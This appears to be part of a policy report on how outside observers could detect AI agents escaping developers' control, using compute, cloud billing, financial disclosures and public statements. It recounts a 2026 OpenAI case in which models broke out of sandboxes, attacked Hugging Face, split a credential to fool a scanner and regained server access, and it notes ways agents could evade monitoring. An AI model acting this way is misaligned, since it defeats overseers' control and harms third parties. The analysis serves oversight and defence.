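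Looking for the rhythm of training is no more promising at this scale. The smallest training run that Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect used 20% of a site's computing load, which at Colossus 2 would be about 189 megawatts, or 126,000 accelerators. Their simulated sites also had small, permitted training runs in the background, each using 1.25% of the load. At Colossus 2, each of these would use about 12 megawatts, so the detector treats training runs eight times as large as the rogue deployment as normal. Agents carrying out a task would also mostly be running inference rather than training.

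The utility company's meter may not measure all the electricity a site uses. SpaceXAI has installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to help power Colossus 2, and an observer would need readings from those too.

The same 1.5 megawatts would be obvious at a smaller site, such as a university computing centre that normally uses 5 megawatts, where it would raise consumption by 30%.

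### The same thousand on rented chips

A cloud provider bills each customer separately, so it knows how many machines an account is renting, of what type and for how long. Its records are accurate to the machine and usually to the minute, but they can be wrong about who is using the account, and they don't show why the machines were rented.

Suppose the number of accelerators that a customer rents normally varies with a standard deviation of 10%. By the same rule of three standard deviations, an extra 1,000 stand out if they exceed 30% of the customer's usual number:

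largest account in which 1,000 extra accelerators show = 1,000 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3,300 accelerators

A biotechnology company that usually rents 200 accelerators and suddenly has 1,200 is far over the limit. A new account that starts with 1,000 has no history to compare with, but its size alone is a reason to check it. An AI developer that rents 100,000 would have to increase its use by 30,000 before the rule raised an alarm, so its cloud provider is hardly better able to spot a problem than an electricity company. At Colossus 2, where Anthropic and Cursor are among the users, SpaceXAI could measure each company's share separately but could not tell which of Anthropic's jobs Anthropic's staff had approved.

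The provider can also miss a deployment that is spread across many accounts. A thousand accelerators split evenly among 50 accounts is only 20 per account, which is unremarkable. To detect it, the provider would have to notice that the accounts had something in common, such as a payment card or start time. If the accounts were with several providers, no single provider would have enough information to see the pattern.

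Compute monitoring can therefore detect large training runs at undeclared sites or at sites meant for other work, and copies of a model running on rented chips in accounts that don't normally use many. It can't detect agents that divert chips inside a cluster their developer is authorised to run, and it would probably have missed the attack on Hugging Face too. OpenAI had approved the tests in which its models were running, so the number of chips in use would have given no warning, and the agents needed only a few accounts and machines elsewhere.

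### Should cloud providers check and report their customers?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Two would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, and five include reports on how people use it. Banks already have similar duties to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

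To find rogue agents, a provider would need to do more than copy the banks' identity checks. An agent using a real customer's stolen password would pass, as agents did on Hugging Face. Checking whether a responsible person at the customer knows about the rental would be more useful. When an account's use jumped, the provider could phone someone the customer had named in advance. If the customer is an AI developer, a call is safer than an email, because rogue agents may be able to answer the email.

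If the contact didn't recognise the rental, the provider could suspend the machines, preserve their contents and logs as evidence, and report the case to a regulator. If the contact confirmed the rental, the provider would normally take no further action. Most alerts would end with a phone call, which matters because there would be many. A provider that checked 100,000 accounts every day by the rule of three standard deviations would get about 135 false alarms a day, even if use followed a normal distribution. Limiting the checks to rentals of several hundred accelerators or more would greatly reduce the number of false alarms, but smaller deployments would go unexamined.

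The privacy objection is that cloud companies would collect customers' identities and watch their behaviour on a government's behalf. A journalist or political activist may have good reasons to rent a server anonymously, and a database of customers' identities is a target for thieves. The main reply is that the threshold can be set high. Few private individuals rent hundreds of accelerators, and the provider needs only the billing records it already keeps, not customers' files. This is convincing for large rentals, but the pressure to lower the threshold will grow if agents can do serious harm with fewer chips. The law could fix the threshold and the time limit for deleting records, so that a provider or regulator could not quietly change either.

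Developers have a different worry, which is that the size and timing of a rental can reveal when they are training their next model. The chip provider may also be a competitor. SpaceXAI, for example, develops its own models while providing chips to Anthropic. Reporting duties would tell the provider little that it can't already see, so the main concern is who else would learn it. A report could state that a customer's use had passed a threshold and that nobody could explain the rise, without giving exact figures or describing the work. NERC's alert addresses a similar problem by protecting confidential information and anonymizing companies' answers before they go to the federal energy regulator. A report of a possible rogue deployment could not be anonymous, because the regulator has to know whom to call, but the regulator could keep the name from competitors.

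A harder objection to answer is that providers would have little reason to report their best customers. A developer that rents 100,000 accelerators is worth a great deal to its provider, and the provider could lose the contract over a mistaken report. Legal protection for reports made in good faith, with penalties for ignoring an unexplained rise, would give providers more reason to report. Neither would help where the developer owns the data centre, because no separate company keeps records of who uses the chips.

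## Looking for anomalies in money

Renting chips generates invoices. Accountants, lenders, insurers and payment companies keep financial records for their own purposes, usually on systems that a developer's AI agents can't reach.

### Who sees which trace

| Trace | Who sees it first | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained cloud or AI-service bill | The cloud vendor, then the account holder's finance staff | A forgotten test or a busy month |
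| Chip spending out of line with revenue or research output | Management and auditors; investors later, as a total | Buying capacity ahead of a new model |
| Sudden security spending | The security firm and the developer's finance staff | An ordinary break-in, or preparing to sell shares |
| Money set aside for legal claims | Lawyers and auditors; the public if the sum is large | A copyright or customer dispute |
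| Insurance claim | The broker and the insurer | Any other insured loss |
| Halted purchases | Suppliers, and lenders who finance the equipment | A delayed building, or better chips on the way |
| Payments by the agents themselves | Card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | A customer's agent shopping with permission |

Security spending, legal reserves and insurance claims appear only once somebody at the company knows that something is wrong, so they can help expose a cover-up but not a problem the developer hasn't noticed. Bills and payments can reveal such a problem because they don't depend on what the developer knows.

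Under US accounting rules, a company records a legal loss when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in a note to its financial statements. Auditors ask the company's lawyers about pending claims and may hear of an incident that management has kept from the public. Other readers of the financial statements usually see one total for many disputes.

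Insurers may also learn of an incident early, because a customer that delays reporting a claim can lose its cover. They are less useful for the largest incidents. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-sale prospectus warned that there might be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside model evaluators expose the company to unlimited liability for certain claims. An evaluator that claimed under such an agreement would have its own record of the incident.

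If a developer suddenly stopped paying for chips, its lenders would notice quickly. Anthropic says that failing to meet certain obligations could put it in default on other agreements. But lenders would probably suspect a cash shortage long before they suspected rogue agents.

An agent needs little money to cover its running costs. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent would use about $75 of a commercial AI service a day, or roughly $27,000 a year, which a card company would not find unusual. In an experiment they describe, an agent publishing a phone app cut its running costs tenfold without anyone suggesting it. An agent that breaks into other people's machines may not pay at all, and one that does pay could use cryptocurrency. Most cryptocurrencies have public payment records, but these list account addresses rather than names, so an observer would often need help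 from an exchange that had checked its customer's identity to identify the payer.

### A thousand accelerators in the accounts

At $3 an hour each, a thousand rented accelerators running all year would cost:

1,000 × $3 × 8,760 hours = $26.3 million

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen's account of the prospectus. Half a year of the rental would cost $13.1 million, or 0.15% of that.

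Auditors look at far more than the published totals, but they too concentrate on sums large enough to matter. A common rule of thumb is 0.5% to 1% of revenue. For Anthropic's half-year revenue of $16.3 billion, the lower figure is $81.5 million, about the cost of running 6,200 accelerators for the whole six months. An auditor might still pick an invoice for less in a sample, but would normally look no further if the developer's finance staff confirmed that the bill and the machines were genuine.

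Revenue figures can differ by much more than this without anyone breaking a rule. In September 2026 the press put OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a year, at $70 billion. The following month, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The higher figure came from recalculating OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, so that investors could compare the two companies. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can count the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales.

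The $20 billion gap is about 760 times the yearly cost of the thousand accelerators. Comparing a developer's chip spending with its revenue is an obvious test, but a gap this large makes it very unreliable. The same chip bill would look 40% larger relative to revenue with the lower figure than with the higher one. No money had gone missing, though, and a difference in revenue doesn't by itself hide a cost.

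Comparing a developer's finances with those of earlier periods works little better while it is growing so fast. Anthropic's computing costs were twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. An unexplained 0.15% would be impossible to notice against a change that large. Research output is even less useful as a measure, because developers keep much of their research secret and many experiments fail.

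Agents could take over idle chips without adding to Anthropic's bill, because its infrastructure contracts can require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. One equipment lease alone commits it to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

Public accounts are better at revealing large commitments, and the best source is sometimes another company's filing. While Anthropic was still private, SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to buy computing power for more than $1 billion a month, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX IPO live updates* (2026). An observer who knew the contract's usual size could notice if SpaceX later reported that it had shrunk or ended. Suppliers see much more of a developer's spending. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts discussed in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

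The rental would still be obvious at a biotechnology firm that usually rents 200 accelerators, where it would raise the monthly bill from about $440,000 to $2.6 million. Any public accounts the firm published would come out months later.

### What securities law makes companies disclose

Since 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent company news, has required companies listed in the United States to report "material" cybersecurity incidents. A company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact within four business days of deciding that it is material, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. It may not delay that decision unreasonably. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A $26 million bill would hardly be material at a large developer,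 but the news that its agents had run it up might be.

The rule, which was not written with AI agents in mind, defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on or through the company's own information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. Agents reading 956 secrets inside OpenAI would fit that description. Their attack on Hugging Face fits less well, because the data in danger belonged to somebody else. The rule also can't force a company to report an incident it hasn't discovered.

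A company that judges an incident immaterial can stay silent or report it voluntarily under Item 8.01, which has no deadline. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that companies increasingly choose Item 8.01 for such cases, so an observer should search Item 8.01 filings too. The observer should also check for later amendments. River Financial, for example, reported an incident on 25 June 2026 and amended its report three times, according to the data vendor's guide *Cybersecurity Incidents*.

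In late 2026 these rules applied to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had been listed for years, and to two newly listed companies, SpaceX and Anthropic. SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI in February, went public in June. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI was still private. It had sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus by June but expected to be ready to list only in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

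So when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations in 2026, only Meta was subject to Item 1.05. Even in Meta's case, the public learned of the break-in from a news report.

The requirement may not last. In April 2026 financial trade associations urged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to abolish Item 1.05, arguing in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026) that older, more general rules were enough. In May the SEC proposed letting companies report results every six months instead of every three, according to PLI's *Two Major ACT (Advance, Clarify and Transform) Proposed Rules*. If a company chose to do this, the costs of an incident in early July might not appear in its regular accounts until the following year.

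Prospectuses and annual reports also list risks, and Anthropic's list is strikingly direct. Nolan quotes its warning that misbehaviour inside the company could result in "models operating outside of our intended controls". But this is one of many warnings in a risk section of about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The warning also describes something that might happen, so investors can't tell from it whether it already has. A company can be penalised for such wording if it knows the event has already happened. In 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of intrusions linked to the SolarWinds attack.

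### Wirecard, 2015–2020

Judging from its accounts alone, the German payments company Wirecard was a success. It reported revenue of about €2 billion for 2018, up roughly a third, and that September it replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Its auditor, EY, approved the accounts every year. The weak point was the profit, much of which supposedly came from partner companies in Asia and the Middle East that processed payments where Wirecard had no licence. The cash from this business supposedly sat in accounts controlled by a trustee.

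In April 2015, Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* began a series of articles on inconsistencies in Wirecard's accounts. Later that year J Capital, a research firm whose clients included short sellers, reported that Wirecard's Asian operations looked much smaller than the company claimed. In 2016, short sellers accused Wirecard of helping to launder money. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on suspected forged contracts in Singapore, using internal documents it had obtained. Its reporters also went to the Philippines to look for Wirecard's business partners, and found a retired seaman's family home at one partner's address. In October 2019 the newspaper published internal spreadsheets listing customers of a partner in Dubai, and several of those customers said they had never heard of the partner.

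The German financial regulator, BaFin, treated Wirecard's critics as the more likely wrongdoers. In February 2019 it banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months, which it had never done for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters and several short sellers, on suspicion of market manipulation. BaFin supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary but regarded the parent as a technology company. It had asked a private accounting panel to examine the parent's books, but the panel had not finished when Wirecard collapsed 16 months later.

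A simple check finally exposed the fraud. Wirecard had hired another audit firm, KPMG, to clear its name, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the partner business. In June two Philippine banks said that documents showing €1.9 billion in trustee accounts were false. EY refused to approve the accounts, and Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June, more than five years after McCrum's first articles. For several years EY had relied on documents from the trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of asking the bank in Singapore that supposedly held the money.

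The missing sum was about 80 times the yearly cost of the thousand accelerators, yet it went undetected through several annual audits. An observer checking an AI developer's computing bill should likewise get confirmation directly from the cloud company, using contact details not supplied by the developer. The short sellers wanted the share price to fall, but that was no reason to ignore them, because their claims were specific enough for BaFin to check.

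Once a company lists its shares, short sellers can profit if the price falls. By the summer of 2026, they had bet against 34% of SpaceX's freely traded shares, according to XTB's *SpaceX shares drop 6% after earnings*. Most presumably thought the shares were too expensive, but anyone with such a bet has a reason to publicise an incident that the company has hidden.

### Statistical fraud screens

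Analysts can also test accounts for signs of manipulation with a formula. The best-known is the score that the accounting researcher Messod Beneish published in 1999 in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*:

M = −4.84 + 0.920 DSRI + 0.528 GMI + 0.404 AQI + 0.892 SGI + 0.115 DEPI − 0.172 SGAI + 4.679 TATA − 0.327 LVGI

Seven of the eight inputs compare one year with the year before, so each is about 1 if nothing has changed. They cover unpaid customer bills relative to sales (DSRI), profit margins (GMI), assets of uncertain value (AQI), sales growth (SGI), depreciation (DEPI), overheads (SGAI) and debt (LVGI). The eighth, TATA, measures how much of the profit did not arrive as cash. A company with no changes and all its profit in cash scores −2.48, and analysts commonly treat anything above −1.78 as suspicious.

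Beneish tested the formula on companies he had not used to build it. At that cutoff it caught half of the manipulators and wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. Honest companies are much more common, so most alarms are false. If 10 companies in 1,000 were manipulating their accounts, the formula would catch 5 and wrongly flag about 71 honest ones.

Beneish, Lee and Nichols (2013) reported in *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* that the Beneish score had flagged 12 of 17 famous frauds before they became public. But Beneish and Vorst (2022) compared seven screens in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud it caught. They judged all seven too costly for auditors, but found that the Beneish score had a net benefit for investors.

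Fast-growing AI companies would exceed the score's cutoff for innocent reasons. If every other input stayed neutral, sales growth of about 79% would pass it. SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 92% higher than a year earlier, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), and Anthropic's half-year revenue was about 14 times the previous year's. Growth at Anthropic's rate would give a score of about 9.

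Even a perfect version of the score would detect only invented or exaggerated profits, and a developer that has lost control of its agents has no need to invent any. The chips and the bill are real, and a bookkeeper can correctly enter the bill under "computing" without knowing who ordered the work.

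## Reading public statements and staff behaviour

Besides its accounts, a developer publishes safety policies, test results, job advertisements and blog posts. Managers who are hiding a loss of control have to decide whether to change each of these, and outsiders may notice the changes. If managers don't know about the loss of control, they have no reason to change anything.

### Establishing what is normal

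Companies often edit web pages without keeping the old version, so an observer has to save copies before anything goes wrong. The most useful documents to save are the developer's safety framework, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, and its system cards, which report each model's test results and risks. Lists of available models, staff pages and job advertisements are worth saving too. A second copy in a public archive helps if the developer disputes the first.

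The copies show how often each kind of change normally happens. A week without a system card after a model's release is unusual for a developer that published its last ten cards on release day, but normal for one that usually takes three weeks. An observer can also compare developers using surveys such as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers twelve companies.

Some projects already save these pages. Open Terms Archive has checked the terms of 12 AI services, 56 documents in all, twice a day since November 2025. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms and rates the importance of each change.

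These records also show that timing alone is poor evidence, because edits are so frequent that some will fall close to any incident. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to OpenAI's safety page on 24 May 2026, two days before agents at OpenAI were using an internal server to reach the internet. But it also recorded changes to three other OpenAI documents between 24 and 27 May, one of which only removed a phrase from a page header.

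### Which changes matter

| Change | Common innocent cause | More worrying if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent edit to a safety policy | Tidying up, or a new law | It removes a duty that the developer may be failing to meet |
| Missing or late system card | A rushed launch or a minor update | Earlier cards were on time and the developer won't give a date |
| Withdrawn commitment | Pressure from competitors | It concerns containment or monitoring and takes effect at once |
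| Unexplained release delay | Weak test results or too few chips | Customers had a firm date and other projects slip too |
| Model taken out of use | A newer model has replaced it | Customers get no notice and no replacement |
| Statement that narrows between versions | Correction of a mistake | The new wording leaves out a model, system or period that the old one covered |

Changes that cost the developer money deserve the most attention, because companies rarely make them without a strong reason. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release one called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders would have noticed the missing release even without an announcement. OpenAI also deactivated the prototype mainly responsible for the attack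 on Hugging Face, but outsiders could not have noticed this because no customer had ever used the prototype.

### What the trackers have caught

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, uses a tracker called Watchtower to look for changes to safety policies and breaches of them. Gallagher describes several cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

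In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Under its own framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI mentioned activating safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that they might not meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, considered the framework unambiguous.

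The same month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older model and the existing evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the public had been using an unannounced model.

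xAI published its full framework six months late. It included a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. One week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule did not cover coding models. Anthropic changed its rule openly. In February 2026, it dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

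Commercial pressure is enough to explain these cases, and none of them involved a loss of control. They still help in judging how far to trust a developer's statements. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. A developer that has lost control of its agents would be under similar pressure to describe the problem as something milder.

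The Google case also shows that outsiders can sometimes detect a change from a model's behaviour, without any document. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and recorded which requests the models refused. They found evidence of policy changes that the companies had not announced. The technique works only on models that the public can use.

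### Staff who leave and staff who talk

Safety researchers leave the leading developers so often that a single resignation is very weak evidence of lost control. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, left the company, and Leike publicly blamed its priorities. By late August, at least eight more safety researchers had left, according to Fortune (2024). In February 2026, researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings, and one of them, Zoë Hitzig, announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay, according to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*. People who resign over a policy often explain why, which helps an observer set those cases aside.

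A departure is more informative if the person belonged to the small group that would handle an incident, left within weeks of several colleagues, or was forced out by the company. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported in October that OpenAI had fired staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute by comparing the statements, but they can learn from them whom to interview and which documents to request.

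Hiring and working hours are weaker signals. A developer that suddenly advertises for several forensic investigators may have had an incident or may be following a plan made a year earlier. If there was an incident, the advertisements will usually appear weeks after it. Timestamps on public code used to give some idea of when people were working, but coding agents now work at any hour. OpenAI's staff responded to alerts on two Sundays, 5 and 19 July 2026, but their work was on private systems and left no public record.

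Watching staff also raises privacy problems. European data protection law treats information about an identifiable person as personal data even if that person posted it publicly, so anyone compiling profiles of employees needs a legal basis. An observer can avoid most of these problems by counting departures per team and month, naming only senior people whose moves are already public, and leaving out family, health and private accounts. Trying to identify an anonymous reviewer or a reporter's source would be intrusive and, worse, could get an insider fired. Material exposed by a security flaw is also off limits. 凤凰网 reports that in 2026 independent researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. The researchers told the company. An observer who instead kept reading in secret could be committing a crime.

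### How well words and reviews predict misconduct

In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) tested whether executives' language reveals false financial accounts. They used transcripts, from September 2003 to May 2007, of the quarterly calls in which executives present results and answer questions. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later corrected the accounts in question and the correction looked serious. The strictest of their four definitions of "serious" required a formal investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission that led to an enforcement release. They built models from counts of words in categories such as pronouns and emotions, and tested the models on calls they had not used to build them.

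Deceptive executives referred more often to general knowledge and less often to shareholder value. Deceptive chief executives also used more extremely positive words and fewer anxious ones. The models beat a random guess by 6–16%. Where a random guess is right 50 times in 100, the models would be right 53 to 58 times if the margin is proportional, or 56 to 66 if it is in percentage points. Even this small advantage had some financial value, since shares in the companies whose finance chiefs scored highest for deception underperformed by 4–11% a year.

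Other work on verbal cues has had similar results. ASU News (2023) reports that language-based detection is about 65% accurate, compared with 47% for people without any tools. If an observer applied a test with 65% accuracy to 100 company statements, five of them deceptive, it would catch about three of the five and wrongly flag about 33 honest ones.

The method is poorly suited to AI developers. Larcker and Zakolyukina assume that executives know their accounts are false, so the method can't reveal a problem that managers haven't noticed. They chose live calls because executives speak more spontaneously there than in formal reports, which several people write and edit. A blog post about a security incident is much closer to a formal report than to a live call. Their labels also depend on what was discovered, so a call that concealed an undiscovered fraud is labelled truthful.

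Employees may be a better source than executives. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) collected reviews that employees of more than 4,000 listed companies had left on the website Glassdoor from 2008 to 2016, extracted over 11,500 words and matched them with later violations (*Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*). Good Jobs First, whose database of corporate penalties they used, gives "bureaucracy", "favoritism", "hostile" and "strict" as examples of words linked to misconduct. Their measure, based on the reviews, gave at least a year's warning. It tracked the misconduct at the bank Wells Fargo between 2009 and 2013, years before the scandal over two million fake accounts broke in 2016.

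Campbell and Shang's measure clearly separated high-risk from low-risk companies and improved predictions on data they had not used to build it. It therefore beat chance, but these results can't be converted into a margin like the 6–16% for earnings calls. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports a figure that is easier to interpret, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations in employees' overall ratings of their companies during misconduct that was not yet public. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a rating from such a year is lower than one from an ordinary year about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

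That fall came mainly from older employees, those in the company's headquarters state, and those more likely to be managers, all of whom were probably closer to the secret. An observer could look only at reviews from such people, but few companies have enough of these reviews for a reliable average. If 40 people at a developer with several thousand employees knew about a rogue deployment, their reviews would hardly change the overall rating. Both review studies also concern misconduct that companies committed, sometimes for years, whereas a loss of control may be over in a week.

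### OpenAI's public record from May to 21 July 2026

The table lists what outsiders could see before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

| Date | Public sign | Reasonable reading at the time |
|---|---|---|
| By 14 May | A contribution to a public AI-training contest, which OpenAI had quickly closed | A good idea from another participant |
| About 20 May | OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a mathematical conjecture | A research success, and evidence of a powerful model in internal use |
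| 24 May | An edit to OpenAI's safety page | Routine maintenance |
| 16 June | OpenAI published a method for predicting how models will behave after release | Safety research continuing as usual |
| Early July | Joshua Achiam, a former head of its mission alignment team, was leaving | A personal decision after nearly nine years |
| 10 July | Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving as safety merged with research | A reorganisation |
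| 20 July | OpenAI wrote that an internal model had escaped its sandbox | An old problem, now fixed |

The most direct trace of an escape was an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told its model to post results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and submitted its work on GitHub, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Other participants saw the entry before OpenAI closed it, and a series of later records built on it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported one of these, a record of 2,930 steps, on 14 May.

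Code from a sandbox escape was in public use for more than two months before OpenAI explained where it had come from. The other participants had no reason to suspect an escape, because the code was useful and had been submitted in the usual place.

OpenAI's safety publications contained no sign of trouble either. The June method simulated how models would behave after release, and OpenAI had tested it on 120,000 records of internal coding work by agents, according to AI Brief (2026). Anyone judging the company by how much safety research it published would have been reassured, eleven days before agents set off the network scan alert.

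The departures attracted more attention. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* counted Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety figure to leave in two years. The news about him and Achiam came in a single week. If departures were independent, a rate of six in two years would put two or more in the same month only about once every three years, but reorganisations and share listings tend to prompt several at once. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes both a merger of the safety and research teams and preparations for a listing. Gizmodo called what was happening inside the company "anyone's guess". Achiam reportedly told staff that no specific incident had led to his decision (AInauten, *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company*, 2026).

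Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) later reported that a third safety figure, Sandhini Agarwal, also left in July. No public evidence connects any of the three with the agents' behaviour. An observer who had raised the alarm on 10 July because of the departures would have been right about OpenAI by luck. The better clue that week was the memo announcing the reorganisation, in which OpenAI acknowledged that it was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that its release cycles had become much shorter. This suggested that staff had less time to test each model, though the same is true of companies that keep control of their systems.

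OpenAI's post of 20 July revealed much more. It described a model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox where earlier ones had given up. In one case the model had split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI had paused internal use of the model, added monitoring and restored access several weeks before the post. It had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards" since.

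That reassurance covered only one model's internal use after a certain date, not the hacking tests, which ran without the new safeguards. OpenAI's staff had found a server under agents' control on 5 July and had begun stopping the tests the day before the post appeared. The sentence may have been true within its limits, and its author may not have known about the tests, but anyone who took it to mean that OpenAI's agents were under control was already wrong when it was published.

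Before 20 July, nobody outside OpenAI could reasonably have concluded from these signs that the company had lost control. Hugging Face had already announced an attack by unidentified agents that seemed to use a security-research framework, and the paper describing ExploitGym had been public since 11 May, as Willison notes. On 20 July, OpenAI admitted that one of its models had broken out of sandboxes while working on a benchmark. A careful reader could then have asked whether OpenAI had checked its recent hacking tests against Hugging Face's evidence, but this was only one day before the company's own announcement.

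### What employees said, and when

After the attack became public, an OpenAI employee anonymously told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The employee also said that OpenAI carefully monitored agents on its coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default.

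One anonymous remark is weak evidence, since the speaker may be guessing or have a grievance. The one TIME published on 24 July was better than most because it included a technical detail that others could check. A month later, OpenAI's report confirmed that the company had not been monitoring the models' written reasoning in those tests, and described incidents going back to May. A regulator who took the remark seriously could have asked about earlier incidents as soon as it was published.

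The most useful warning stayed private for longer. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could launch on time. The *New York Times* reported this on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the passage. Nothing the company published between May and July pointed to the emails. Leaks like these often come too late to stop an incident but can correct the official account of it.

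### When the wording changes

OpenAI's description of the main model changed several times after the disclosure. On 21 July, OpenAI called it "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, the company called it a research prototype never intended for release. In August, OpenAI described it as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". These descriptions can all be true, because a model can be more capable without being larger and "pre-release" can loosely mean "unreleased". But the later wording made the model seem less exceptional and further from the company's products. OpenAI left its original text in place beneath dated updates, so outsiders could easily compare the versions. If a company overwrites the page, they need an archived copy.

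The update of 28 July also stated that no model planned for upcoming release had been "involved in exploiting Hugging Face". That sentence was accurate, but it covered only that attack and left out an incident on 19 July, in which a different internal model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI disclosed the incident in its August report, which said the model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next release. OpenAI stressed that the two were distinct models with different later training.

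To catch such omissions, an observer can list the models, systems and dates that a reassuring statement covers, then ask the company about everything else. In this case, the question would have been whether any model related to a forthcoming one had attacked anything other than Hugging Face. An observer could have asked it four weeks before the answer came out.

### Warrant canaries

Some internet companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret government order for users' data. If an order arrives and forbids them to mention it, they stop publishing the statement so that readers can infer what happened. This is called a warrant canary, after the birds miners took underground to detect gas. Reddit's transparency report for 2014 contained one, and its report for 2015 did not. When users asked why, the chief executive said he had been advised not to say anything either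 way. Few cases are that clear, because companies also drop or reword these statements by accident.

An AI developer could similarly have a named executive sign a statement on the first of each month that no AI agent at the company had gained unauthorised access to the internet or another network in the previous month. The wording would have to stay the same and cover tests as well as products. Managers hiding an escape would then have to withhold the statement or sign a false one, which could lead to lawsuits or prosecution.

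A canary is much less useful if the executive who signs it doesn't know what has happened. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in May, but an executive could have signed one in good faith on 1 June, because the team that noticed had not told everyone who needed to know. It would be more useful if the heads of research and security also signed it, after asking their teams. If agents might control staff accounts, the signatories should also confirm it in person or by telephone.

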